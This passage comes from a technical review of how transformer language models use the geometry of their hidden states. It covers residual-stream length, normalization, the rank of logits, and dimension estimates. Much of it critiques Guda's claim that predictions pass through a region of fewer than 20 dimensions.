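If a state of length 10 receives 50 updates of length 10, each perpendicular to the current state, it ends with a length of about 71. If all the updates point in the same direction as the state, it ends with a length of 510. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes the aligned case as typical of early training, when layer outputs point in roughly the same direction as the original embedding.

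Vector length also varies between positions. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attention head in layer 3 of GPT-2 Medium raises the length at the first position from about 500 to 3,600. The first token's vector is usually close to ten times as long as those of other tokens. Guda's measurements don't include this difference because they were taken at the last token.

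The next layer receives a normalized copy of the state, so the state's length has little direct effect on what that layer computes, but it does affect how far the layer's update can turn the state. A perpendicular update of length 10 turns a state of length 50 by about 11 degrees, but a state of length 500 by only about 1 degree. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su et al., 2026) cites earlier work on this "curse of depth", in which later layers contribute less and less. The factor √d/‖r‖ in the derivative above also weakens the training signal that reaches a long state through normalization. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) therefore calls length nearly free in the forward pass but consequential in the backward pass.

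The residual stream's growth thus limits how much a late layer can change the prediction, whatever the direction of its update. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists several remedies. Some shrink each layer's input or renormalize its output, and others replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones.

### Changing direction and changing length

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared the importance of direction and length by changing the states of running models. They either rotated a state in a random direction while keeping its length, or scaled it up or down while keeping its direction, and both changes moved the state by the same distance δ. Their main experiments used Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions and LayerNorm, on 281 sentences from WikiText. They changed every position at each of layers 8 to 15, where states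 typically have lengths between 15 and 25. The loss without these changes was 4.107 nats.

| Distance δ | Loss increase from scaling | Loss increase from rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 |

Rotation did about 43 times as much damage as scaling at the smallest distance and about twice as much at a distance of 10. The comparison at a distance of 20 is unreliable because shortening a state of length 15 by 20 reverses its direction, so some of the supposed changes in length were probably also changes in direction.

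Scaling a state has an effect even though the next LayerNorm cancels it, because later updates are still added at their usual size. If a state becomes 25% longer, the next update is only 80% as large relative to it. This may be why scaling did more harm than rotation in a test of subject–verb agreement. At a distance of 5, scaling lowered accuracy by 20.4 percentage points from 89.5%, while rotation lowered it by 1.6 points. Vardhan and Teja suggest that a state's length encodes a word's depth in the sentence structure, but they report a correlation of only 0.142, which accounts for about 2% of the variance.

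Rotation affects the loss more than scaling does, but this isn't evidence that a small set of directions is important. Scaling changes only the state's length, which is one of 1,024 dimensions, while a random rotation spreads its effect over the other 1,023. At a distance of 5, a random rotation moves the state by only about 0.5 within any ten fixed directions perpendicular to the state. The later layers also amplified rotation more, turning initial changes of 5 into final-layer displacements of 124 for rotation and 39 for scaling. The increase in loss therefore reflects processing throughout the network as well as the final readout.

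The main result, that rotation does more damage than scaling, held in the larger Pythia-1.4B and in OPT-1.3B, both of which use LayerNorm. It reversed in TinyLlama-1.1B, the only RMSNorm model Vardhan and Teja tested, where scaling did about five times as much damage as rotation at a distance of 2. They suspect that the type of normalization explains the reversal, but RMSNorm cancels a change of scale just as LayerNorm does, and the effect of normalization can't be separated from other differences using one model. The same distance may also be a much larger fraction of the state's length in one model than in another. Guda cites the Pythia result as support for the importance of direction, but Guda's study includes Llama and Qwen models, which use RMSNorm.

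### Models trained on a sphere

If a fixed length forced predictions through a harmful bottleneck, fixing the length throughout the network should do more harm. In *nGPT*, Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) trained models that rescale the residual stream to length 1 after every attention and MLP update. These models also keep the embeddings and the vectors in the weight matrices at length 1.

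This design limits confidence, whatever the number of dimensions. With unit-length states and unit-length rows, every logit lies between −1 and 1, so in a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, no token could have a probability above about 0.006%. Multiplying the logits by a learned scale removes the limit. With a scale of about 16, a token whose row points in the same direction as the state can reach a probability of 99% if the other rows are perpendicular to the state. nGPT learns one such scale per token. An ordinary transformer can get the same effect by learning longer rows or larger normalization weights.

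nGPT, with 1 billion parameters and a context of 4,000 tokens, needed 20,000 training steps to reach the loss that an ordinary model reached after 200,000. Each step took 80% longer, so the saving in time was smaller. Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026), in *Training nGPT*, later tested a 30-billion-parameter version that combines transformer layers with another type of sequence layer. It needed about half as many training tokens as its unnormalized counterpart. The researchers also changed the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule, and did not test every component separately, so the gain can't be attributed to normalization alone.

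Zhang and colleagues made a narrower change, using layers that rotate the residual stream without changing its length. In small GPT models with 24 and 36 layers, this gave a lower loss than several ways of placing LayerNorm, including the standard one, and training remained stable in settings where the standard design failed.

A fixed length doesn't seem to make the internal computation narrower either. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) compared the effective dimension of the feed-forward layers in GPT-2 and nGPT models with d = 768. As these layers became wider, nGPT used the added width more evenly than GPT-2. The measurement was made inside the feed-forward layers, so the final states could still vary along fewer directions.

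Some tasks do need length. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), keeping the residual stream on a sphere helped small models generalize sooner on modular arithmetic, but failed on a task built on the permutations of five items. Even so, given the language-model results, losing the length dimension is unlikely to be a serious obstacle to prediction. We can't tell from those results whether the linear readout encourages a narrow region, because all these language models still have a linear readout.

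### Models without LayerNorm

Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from trained GPT-2 models by replacing the division by each state's standard deviation with division by a fixed average. They did this one normalization step at a time, fine-tuning the model to recover before moving on to the next. When they removed every step at once, the damage was too great for the models to recover. In the finished models, the logits are a linear map of the final hidden state, plus a constant.

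On held-out web text, the four models without LayerNorm had losses 0.014 to 0.067 nats higher than models that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap. GPT-2 can therefore predict nearly as well without normalization at inference time, and if its predictions pass through a narrow region, dividing by the vector's length isn't what keeps them there.

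Length was still partly constrained, though. Baroni and colleagues added a penalty during fine-tuning for differences in length between positions, because large differences made training unstable. The first token's length stayed between about 300 and 500 instead of rising to 3,600. They saw this change even in runs without the penalty, which suggests that the models learned to keep lengths similar across positions once normalization no longer did so.

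Without normalization, an unusually long state produces unusually large logits. After normalization was removed, the average entropy of GPT-2 Medium's predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, so the model became more confident. Part of the cause may be that neurons which regulate confidence through the normalization scale no longer had an effect. In GPT-2 XL, the average loss on a broader text collection rose from 2.44 to 130, while the median rose only from 1.01 to 1.09. A very small number of extremely overconfident predictions caused this gap between the average and the median, which almost disappeared when Baroni and colleagues filtered out sequences with tokens that never occurred in the fine-tuning data.

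The fine-tuning lasted only 300 to 800 steps and started from models trained with LayerNorm. If that earlier training had confined the information needed for prediction to a few directions, such brief fine-tuning could have left it confined there.

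## How many dimensions logits and hidden states are measured to occupy

The output layer and final normalization don't confine predictions to far fewer than d dimensions, so any narrower region must come from training. One way to look for one is to run a trained model on many prompts and count the directions along which its logits or hidden states vary. The logit count tests whether models reach the ceiling on rank, and the hidden-state count tests for a small effective dimension. Neither count shows which directions affect the prediction.

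### Logits span the full hidden width

The logits for all prompts span at most d dimensions, so anyone who collects enough of them can work out d, even if the developer keeps it secret. Two groups did this in 2024. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) first tested the idea on open models whose d was known.

| Model | Hidden width | Measured dimension of the logits |
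|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 |

Rounding errors would give almost any large table of logits full rank, so Carlini and colleagues sorted the singular values and looked for the largest relative drop, which separates real variation from rounding error. GPT-2 Small was the only model for which the number of values before the drop differed from the hidden dimension by more than one. At higher numerical precision, it also uses all 768 dimensions, but the weakest dozen or so are much weaker than the rest.

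Carlini and colleagues measured widths of 1,024 for OpenAI's deployed model ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also measured gpt-3.5-turbo, and OpenAI confirmed their number but asked them not to publish it. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) estimated the same model's width at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

Such measurements can detect even the single dimension that LayerNorm removes. The learned shift β normally restores this dimension by moving all the states away from the origin. When Carlini and colleagues cancelled β by subtracting the average logits, the last singular value dropped in models with LayerNorm but not in models with RMSNorm.

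These results rule out a hard limit far below d. If training had confined the normalized states to 50 dimensions, or flattened all but 50 directions of the unembedding, the singular values would have dropped after the 50th. But a weak direction adds as much to the rank as a strong one, provided it stands out from rounding error. As a proposed defense, Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 256 extra directions of random noise, too weak to affect its predictions materially, and the model then appeared to have 1,024 dimensions. Logits could therefore span all d dimensions even if only a few of them mattered much.

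### Logits over longer continuations

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, arrange logits for positions beyond the next token in an extended logit matrix. Each row is a history, such as "She poured the milk into the", and each column is a future, such as "cup and drank", paired with a candidate token, such as "it". Each entry is the candidate's logit after the history followed by the future, minus the average logit of all tokens in that context. The columns with an empty future form the one-token table of the earlier sections, except that the average has been subtracted.

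A low rank here would mean that the logits at every later step are weighted sums of a few numbers computed from the history. The one-token limit does not imply this. Suppose d = 1 and the vocabulary has two tokens, whose rows in W are 1 and −1. Let the state be 1 when future X follows history A or future Y follows history B, and 0 for the other two combinations. Giving the logits for both futures then takes two numbers from the history, even though d = 1.

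| History | X, token 1 | X, token 2 | Y, token 1 | Y, token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In every context the two logits form a multiple of (1, −1), so the one-token table has rank 1. The extended matrix has rank 2 because neither row is a multiple of the other. With n histories and n futures, the same construction gives rank n, even when d is small. A transformer also doesn't have to compress the history into one vector, because attention at later positions can read the vectors stored for every earlier token.

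Golowich and colleagues built a matrix from up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, taken from text such as Wikipedia articles. They kept 50 likely tokens per future, so the matrix had up to about 5 billion entries. They do not give a single rank, because the singular values decline gradually. The i-th value is roughly proportional to i^−α. On Wikipedia text, α was between 0.536 and 0.573 for the five trained models: two OLMo models, a Llama, a Gemma and Mamba, which is not a transformer. For an untrained OLMo model, α was 0.374.

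If the exponent α is above 1/2, a fixed rank is enough to approximate the matrix to any given relative accuracy, however large the matrix grows, whereas below 1/2 the necessary rank grows with the matrix. The fixed rank can still be enormous. For a matrix of unlimited size, the relative error of the best rank-r approximation falls as r^(1/2 − α), so halving the error requires about 13,000 times the rank when α is 0.573 and 230 million times the rank when α is 0.536. The fitted exponents are already close to 1/2, and Golowich and colleagues note that they tend to fall slightly as the matrix grows.

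Predictions provide better evidence for a useful low-rank structure. For ranks from 5 to 500, the average KL divergence between the model's predictions and the approximation's fell steadily as rank increased and depended little on the size of the matrix. In another experiment, Golowich and colleagues expressed a target history as a weighted sum of many others. They then generated 15 tokens by combining the logits that OLMo-1B gave after the other histories, without showing it the target history during generation. The KL divergence from the model's own predictions totaled 2.85 over the 15 tokens, compared with 10.79 when they fitted the weights using only the token immediately after each history. With those weights, the predictions went wrong after the first token or so, which shows that relationships between next-token logits predict longer continuations poorly.

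The untrained OLMo model lacks the low-rank structure even though its output layer has the same shape as the trained model's, so the shape of the output layer can't explain the structure. The finding concerns how compactly a trained model summarizes text for all its later predictions. It doesn't show that each prediction depends on only a few directions of the final hidden state.

### Intrinsic dimension from layer to layer

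Hidden states can be low-dimensional even when the logits have full rank. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2025) estimated the dimension of the states after each layer in OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. All of these models have 32 layers and a hidden width of 4,096. The text came from books, Wikipedia and the Pile, a large mixed collection of training text. Each estimate used only the states at the last position of 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens.

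The GRIDE estimator uses the distances between neighboring states. In D dimensions, the number of points within a given distance grows as the distance to the power D, so including twice as many neighbors requires a distance 2^(1/D) times as large. This factor is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten. GRIDE finds the D that best fits the observed distance ratios. This D, called the intrinsic dimension, is the number of independent ways a state can vary locally, even if the states lie on a curved surface.

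The intrinsic dimension was on the order of ten in all five models. In four of them, it had a peak that started around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while OPT's peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second peak toward the end of the network was lower than the first, except in OLMo, where the two were equally high. Cheng and colleagues retested two of the models, Pythia and OPT, on sequences of 128 tokens and got very similar results.

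The middle peak seems to come from processing language. Untrained models didn't have this peak, and the dimension stayed low in every layer when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words. Hidden states at the peak also held less information about surface features, such as sentence length, and were better suited to tasks involving syntax and meaning.

If the output layer forced the hidden states through a bottleneck, their dimension should shrink toward the output and be lowest in the last layers. The decline after the middle peak fits this, but the second peak does not. The dimension is also far below 4,096 in layers far from the output, so a low value near the end doesn't by itself show that the output layer is responsible.

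### Compression by a single long vector

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict this picture, because it finds the strongest compression in the middle layers. Both studies include Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B. The difference is that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared the states at all positions in one prompt, while Cheng and colleagues compared the states at the last positions of many sequences.

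The compression within a prompt comes from massive activations, a few very large coordinates that usually appear at the first position. Suppose the first token's vector has length 1,000 and 100 other tokens have vectors of length 10, all perpendicular. The first vector contributes 1,000,000 to the total squared length and the others contribute 10,000 together, so 99% of the total lies in one direction. If we use squared lengths in place of variances, the participation ratio is 1.02 with the first token and 100 without it.

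Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove more generally that the largest squared singular value of a prompt's hidden states is at least the squared length of the first token's vector plus the squared lengths of the other vectors' projections onto it. The states are therefore nearly one-dimensional whenever the first vector is long enough compared with the others, whichever way they point.

They checked this on about 7,500 math word problems with six models. In the early layers, the length of the first token's vector grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and the entropy of the states fell at the same point. Entropy measures how evenly the states' total squared length is spread across directions, and it is zero if they all lie along one direction. To test the cause, they removed the first MLP layer's update to the first token in Llama-3-8B. Entropy then stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of falling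 to 0.02.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also describes massive activations as appearing abruptly in a single layer and then keeping a stable direction. However, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that these activations develop in more than one stage in Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B.

We can infer little from this compression about how much the middle layers can represent. Each layer's input is a normalized copy of the residual stream, in which the first token's vector is about as long as the others. Linear classifiers trained on the hidden states also did best between 25% and 75% of the way through the network, where compression was strongest, so those hidden states still contained the information the classifiers needed.

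In roughly the last 15% of the layers, the other tokens' vectors grow. The first token's vector goes from more than 1,000 times their length to less than ten times, and the states spread over more directions again. By this measure too, the states occupy the fewest dimensions well before the prediction.

### The last layers

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, analyzed the states separately from the updates that each layer adds to them. They measured effective rank, another soft count of directions, in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 16 million tokens of mixed text. The effective rank of the states rose over roughly the first fifth of the layers and then stayed about constant to the end. The only exception was Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the smaller models, where it dipped by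 about 80 dimensions in the middle layers.

The effective rank of the updates, by contrast, peaked in the middle layers and fell in roughly the last fifth of layers in seven of the eight models, while the updates' length grew by up to ten times. The last layers therefore add large updates along fewer directions, but the hidden states do not narrow to the same degree. Lombardo and colleagues averaged their measures over batches of tokens. If each batch contained few tokens, its size would limit the estimate and could make the layers look more alike than they are.

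Much of the information about a model's final choice is present before the last layers, which help turn it toward directions that the unembedding can use. In the middle layers, the logit lens's top guess matched the model's final choice at only about 3–10% of positions, while a lens with a learned correction for each layer matched it at about 56%. The logit lens's match rate rose to 30–50% only in the last layers.

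Lombardo and colleagues also point to their earlier finding that the learned correction needs a rank of only 3–10% of d to work as well as one of full rank. They take this as a sign that predictive information is concentrated in a small subspace. The step from one to the other is doubtful, because the correction is an addition to the state. With r for the state at some layer, the lens computes

r′ = (I + A)r + b

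and passes r′ through the final normalization and the unembedding. Only A has low rank. The identity matrix I passes on the whole state, so the lens can still use all d dimensions. After the last layer, the lens needs no correction at all and A can be zero, but this does not mean that the prediction depends on zero dimensions.

### Why the estimates disagree

These measurements give anything from about one dimension to several thousand, partly because the estimators count different things. Take a state with 4,096 coordinates that depend on a single angle t:

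(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 2048t, sin 2048t)

If t is spread evenly around the circle, every coordinate has a variance of 1/2 and no two coordinates are correlated, so the participation ratio is 4,096. But t alone determines each state, so the states lie on a curve that spans all 4,096 dimensions, and a nearest-neighbor estimator with enough points would give an intrinsic dimension of 1.

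The participation ratio can also be far lower than the other counts. Suppose 4,096 coordinates vary independently, one with a standard deviation of 100 and the rest with a standard deviation of 1. The variances add up to 14,095 and their squares to about 100 million, so the participation ratio is about 2. The rank is still 4,096 because every coordinate varies. Removing the large coordinate raises the participation ratio to 4,095.

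A massive activation can dominate the participation ratio only if it varies among the states in the sample. If it takes nearly the same value in every state, subtracting the mean removes it. The same activation can therefore dominate a sample of positions from one prompt, where only the first token has it, but have little effect on a sample of first tokens from many prompts.

Noise distorts nearest-neighbor estimates at very short distances, and the curvature of the surface distorts them at long distances, so Cheng and colleagues looked for a range in between where the estimate was stable. In high dimensions there may be no such range. With 10,000 points spread evenly through 100 dimensions, a point's 5,000th neighbor would be only about 9% farther away than its nearest one. Hardly any neighborhood is local in such a case, and the estimates tend to come out too low.

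### How the number of prompts affects the estimate

Any measure of this kind also depends on sample size, because n prompts can reveal at most n − 1 dimensions once the mean is subtracted. Carlini and colleagues saw a similar limit in the logits of Pythia-1.4B. They did not subtract the mean, so n prompts could reveal n dimensions. The number of clearly nonzero singular values equaled the number of prompts up to 2,048 prompts, then stopped growing.

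The participation ratio approaches its true value more gradually. For independent prompts whose states follow a Gaussian distribution with a true participation ratio P, the estimate from n prompts is given approximately by

1/estimate ≈ 1/P + 1/(n − 1)

The second term appears because chance makes some directions look more important in the sample than they are. If P is 1,000 and n is 224, the right side is 0.0010 + 0.0045 = 0.0055, and the estimate is about 182. The estimate gets closer to 1,000 as the number of prompts increases.

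| Number of prompts | Estimate if P = 4 | Estimate if P = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.6 | 38 |
| 224 | 3.9 | 182 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 909 |
| 100,000 | 4.0 | 990 |

A dimension estimate close to the number of prompts mostly reflects the sample size. Guda's estimate of about four dimensions is far below the 224 questions used to measure it, so the small number of questions alone can't explain it.

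The questions may still have been too similar. Suppose the states for one topic vary along four directions with equal variance, and every new topic adds four directions of its own. If we ignore differences between the topics' average states, 10,000 or more questions about one topic give a participation ratio of about 4, while 10,000 divided evenly among 25 topics give about 100.

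## The claim that prediction passes through a narrow region

The figure of about four dimensions is part of a larger claim by Guda, who proposed in August 2026 that a model's computation reaches its predictions through a region of fewer than 20 effective dimensions, and that the region stays about the same size however wide the model is. The supporting measurements are of the effective dimension of the hidden states. Because the proposed cause is the linear readout, the claim also needs evidence that the narrow region is the part of the state that the unembedding uses.

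### The signal-to-noise argument

The top token's lead over one competitor is w · h, where w is the difference between the two tokens' rows of W. In Guda's argument, variation in the background, meaning everything else that the residual stream holds, counts as noise if it cuts into this lead. If the background varies independently along orthogonal directions eᵢ with variances λᵢ, the variance it adds to the lead is

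Σ λᵢ (w · eᵢ)²

With 1,000 background directions of variance 1, each with w · eᵢ = 0.1, the lead fluctuates with a standard deviation of 3.2, which can easily cancel a lead of 2. If the overlaps were 0.01, the standard deviation would be only 0.3.

A model could reduce this noise by shrinking either the variances or the overlaps. Guda rules out shrinking the variances because states have nearly constant length, so the model can only reduce the overlaps by turning the background away from the directions that the readout responds to. Guda also argues that these directions must stay few, because the more of the space they occupy, the more of the background lies close to them. A wider model should therefore keep the same narrow interface and put its extra dimensions into the complement.

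The step that rules out shrinking fails because a state can shrink its variable part and still stay in a thin shell. The rest of the argument applies to one prompt at a time. If ten tokens are serious candidates on a prompt, the model has to keep noise out of the nine independent differences between their logits. Other prompts have other candidates, and over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the differences between rows of the output matrix generally span all d dimensions. A model could therefore keep noise out of nine directions on every prompt without all prompts sharing a narrow region.

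It is also doubtful that the interface stays the same size as models get wider. Guda describes the readout as fixed and sees no architectural reason for the interface to grow, but the unembedding gains a column with every added dimension, and the logits of trained models span nearly all of those dimensions.

Guda also bounds what outputs can reveal. Let M be the set of directions that the readout responds to appreciably. If a change δ lies entirely outside M, the logits move by at most the length of δ times the largest factor by which W amplifies any direction outside M. This bound grows with the length of δ, so it does not support Guda's conclusion that such a change barely affects the output however large it is. If the factor is 0.01, a change of length 60 can move the logits by 0.6. The bound also does not determine where M lies or how many dimensions it has, so these must be measured.

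### The four-part decomposition

To look for the interface, Guda splits every state into four parts that sum to it. For each prompt, û is the unembedding row of the token the model ranks first in its final output, scaled to length 1. Guda uses the same û at every layer, so differences between layers reflect changes in the states, not in the reference direction.

- P is the part of the state along the prediction direction, û(û · h).
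- D comes from a principal component analysis of the states of all prompts after the removal of P, and keeps the leading axes. Their number is the participation ratio of these remainders, rounded, with a minimum of 2 and a maximum of 12.
- S comes from the same procedure after the removal of D, with a minimum of 4 directions and a maximum of 16.
- F is everything left over, which is about 99% or more of the dimensions.

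P, D and S together form the prediction interface, and F is the complement. In the forum post, Guda explains that "proximity" to the prediction means only a part's place in this sequence. D is "nearer" than F because it has more variance, and no step after the removal of P uses the unembedding. A direction therefore belongs to D if prompts differ strongly along it, whether or not W amplifies it.

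This conflicts with the signal-to-noise argument that a model should keep its high-variance computation away from the readout. The decomposition puts the highest-variance directions into the interface and the lowest-variance ones into the complement. D is an interface only if the unembedding responds strongly to it, but in that case the model has not kept its largest variation away from the readout. Guda replies in effect that D and S stay off the axis of the chosen token, but that axis is only one of the directions that matter for the choice.

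Contrary to Guda's claim, the parts are also not strictly orthogonal unless all prompts predict the same token. P's direction varies by prompt, while D uses the same set of directions for every prompt. Suppose prompt A has the state (3, 1, 0) and the prediction direction (1, 0, 0), and prompt B has the state (1, 3, 0) and the prediction direction (0, 1, 0). Removing P leaves (0, 1, 0) for A and (1, 0, 0) for B. These differ along (−1, 1, 0), so D for prompt A is (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which has a component of −0.5 along A's prediction direction. Guda's check that the four parts add up to the original state can't detect this overlap, because F is whatever remains after the other parts are subtracted. In real models the overlap is probably small, given the large angles described below.

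### Prompts and models

Guda took the state at the last token of each prompt, using three sets of prompts:

- The constrained set has 224 prompts, made from 14 questions about arithmetic, logic, facts and language. Each question has 16 versions, which combine two paraphrases, two ways of restricting the answer, the presence or absence of a cluttered preamble, and two output formats. The answer is always a single token, such as "Yes" or "B".
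- The open-ended set has 96 story openings in 12 categories of eight, such as "The grief hit her suddenly in the middle of the grocery store."
- The diverse set has 84 prompts in 21 groups of four. They include English narrative and analysis, Romance and East Asian languages, code, formal mathematics, instructions and unusual styles such as patent applications.

The eighteen models come from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Mixtral, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. Ten are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them further to follow requests, and eight are base models without this step. The eighteen models have 7 to 120 billion parameters, but their hidden widths vary much less, from 2,880 to 8,192.

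### The dimension counts

The table gives the participation ratios that Guda reports for the ten instruction-tuned models, averaged over five layers.

| Model | Hidden width | D, constrained | S, constrained | F, constrained | D, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2,880 | 2.3 | 11.8 | 48.2 | 17.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2,880 | 3.2 | 12.5 | 64.7 | 17.4 |
| Gemma 9B | 3,584 | 4.7 | 9.0 | 34.0 | 9.3 |
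| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 4.7 | 11.1 | 44.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 8B | 4,096 | 4.0 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 9.3 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 4,096 | 5.0 | 12.3 | 61.1 | 23.4 |
| Gemma 27B | 4,608 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 33.0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen 14B | 5,120 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 45.7 | 14.3 |
| Llama 70B | 8,192 | 4.0 | 9.5 | 36.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen 72B | 8,192 | 4.3 | 10.8 | 42.5 | 12.8 |

On the constrained questions, D averages 4.0 and S averages 10.5. Adding one dimension for P gives the total of fewer than 20. On the open-ended prompts, D averages 13.6. Guda also counted dimensions in five other ways, such as the number of directions needed to cover 90% of the variance. In every case, D was smaller than S, and S was far smaller than F.

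The procedure produces this order whenever variances fall off steeply. Suppose there are 223 directions and the i-th has variance 1/i². Their participation ratio is 2.5. Removing the two directions with the largest variances raises the ratio to 7.7, and removing the next eight raises it to 29. These ratios resemble 4.0, 10.5 and 45, although the example involves no readout. With 8,192 directions instead of 223, the ratios are similar, at 2.5, 7.9 and 32.

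The number of directions in D equals the participation ratio of everything outside the prediction direction, so a value of four describes nearly the whole state. It means that the states for these prompts vary mostly along a few directions, but it does not identify a region that leads to the output.

#### Does the dimension grow with width?

Guda reports correlations with hidden width of 0.27 for D and −0.28 for S on the constrained questions, and −0.29 for D on the open-ended prompts. None is statistically significant. But with only ten models, a correlation of 0.27 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.8, so a strong positive relationship remains possible.

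If D grows as a power of width, the best fit to the values in the table has an exponent of 0.25, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.7. This is evidence against growth in proportion to width, but D could still grow with the square root of width, which would make it 1.7 times as large over the tested range. The interval is probably too narrow, because the fit treats the models as independent, although several come from the same family and the ten models have only six different widths.

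Comparing models within a family avoids some of the differences in design and training. On the open-ended prompts, D falls from 9.3 to 5.9 between the two Gemma models and from 14.3 to 12.8 between the two Qwen models, but rises from 9.3 to 10.7 between the two Llama models. The two GPT-OSS models have nearly equal values, but they also have the same width. Among the base models, on the constrained questions, D rises from 2.9 to 5.0 between Llama 8B and 70B and from 3.6 to 5.4 between Gemma 9B and 27B, and falls slightly for Qwen. Guda describes this as no consistent widening, which is fair, but increases in two of the three base-model families are weak evidence that D is constant.

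F is a natural comparison, and its participation ratio doesn't grow with width either (the correlation in the table is about −0.4). Guda acknowledges this and concludes that extra width adds room without adding effective dimensions anywhere in the residual stream. But if every part of the state behaves this way, the constancy of D is no evidence that the readout keeps it constant. The number of prompts would also have hidden any large growth in F. Once about 14 directions are removed, 224 prompts can vary along at most 209 more, whether the model has 3,000 dimensions or 8,000.

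Guda cites as support an earlier study by Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni, who found intrinsic dimensions of about ten in OPT models with widths from 1,024 to 4,096. They measured the whole state, not a part near the prediction. Their result makes it more plausible that effective dimension depends little on width, but less plausible that this is specific to the interface.

#### What the prompts contribute

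The design of the constrained set limits how many dimensions can appear in it. The averages for 14 questions differ along at most 13 directions. If a change of wording shifted the state in the same way for every question, the 16 versions could add at most 15 more. The set would then vary along at most 28 directions, with most of the variation along fewer, even if the model used thousands of directions over a wider range of text.

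Further experiments in Guda's forum post support the same conclusion. Adding clutter, paraphrasing and changing the format hardly affected the spread of variance, but including more distinct items in the same number of prompts widened it substantially. Differences between groups took up about five or six dimensions in both the constrained and the open-ended set. Nearly all of the gap between the two sets came from the greater variety within the open-ended groups.

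Guda at first attributed the difference to prompt complexity. The post revises this and says that the dimensions describe how states vary across a population of prompts, so they "cannot speak to what happens inside a single pass". This concedes a lot, because the bottleneck in the original argument would have to act in every pass, between the last layer and the next token. The number of dimensions rose from 4 to 14 when the prompts changed, and might rise further with thousands of varied texts, so it can't be the width of such a bottleneck.

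### The angle between the prediction and the main variance

Guda measured the angle between the prediction direction and the axes along which states vary most. The angle averaged 84° to 87° across the layers and the ten instruction-tuned models. Guda takes this as a sign that models separate the readout from their background computation. The angles were smaller in the final layer.

In thousands of dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. The squared cosine of the angle between a random direction in d dimensions and a k-dimensional subspace averages k/d. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions therefore lies about 87° from a 12-dimensional subspace and about 88° from a four-dimensional one. The paper gives neither a formula for its "mean principal angle" nor the number of axes, so the last two columns below instead give the number of axes at which chance alone would produce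 the measured angle in a model of width 4,096.

| Prompt set | Average over layers | Final layer | Axes needed for the average | Axes needed for the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 83.8° | 73° | 48 | 350 |
| Open-ended | 86.7° | 82° | 14 | 79 |
| Diverse | 85.8° | 81° | 22 | 100 |

If Guda used the axes of D, the prediction direction lies somewhat closer to the main variance than a random direction would. In the final layer on the constrained questions, this holds for any number of axes. Even at the smallest width, 2,880, it would take 246 axes for a random direction to produce an angle of 73°, and 224 prompts define at most 223.

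If the signal-to-noise argument is right, the directions important to the readout should be "roughly independent" of the directions with the most variance. The angles in the earlier layers are consistent with this, but independence would also appear if training had no influence on the angle. An angle closer to 90° than expected by chance would be evidence of active separation. In the final layer, where the readout takes place, the angle is farther from 90° than expected by chance.

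Variation at a large angle to the prediction direction can also still affect the readout. The choice between two tokens depends on the difference between their rows. If the rows have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, this difference lies 77° from either row. Variation could then lie exactly along the direction that decides between the two leading tokens and still be almost perpendicular to the prediction direction. For the yes-or-no questions, some variation of this kind must exist, since the model has to give "Yes" a higher logit on some prompts and "No" on others. Guda lists the relation between D, S and the runner-up tokens as untested.

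In a later experiment, scrambling D at about 70% of the network's depth changed the next token on most open-ended prompts. Guda takes this to mean that the prediction direction is a reference point and does not itself carry the content of the prediction. That reading is reasonable, but it means we can learn little from the angle to this one direction about which variation affects the output.

### Folding

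Guda next measured how evenly the states are spread in each part. For every prompt, Guda divided the distance to its eighth-nearest neighbor by the average distance between prompts. A ratio near 1 means that the points are spread evenly, and a lower ratio means that they form local clusters, which Guda interprets as folding. In the final layer, D had the lowest ratio and F the highest in all ten instruction-tuned models and on all three prompt sets. Guda proposes that this happens because D has to pack many distinctions into few dimensions.

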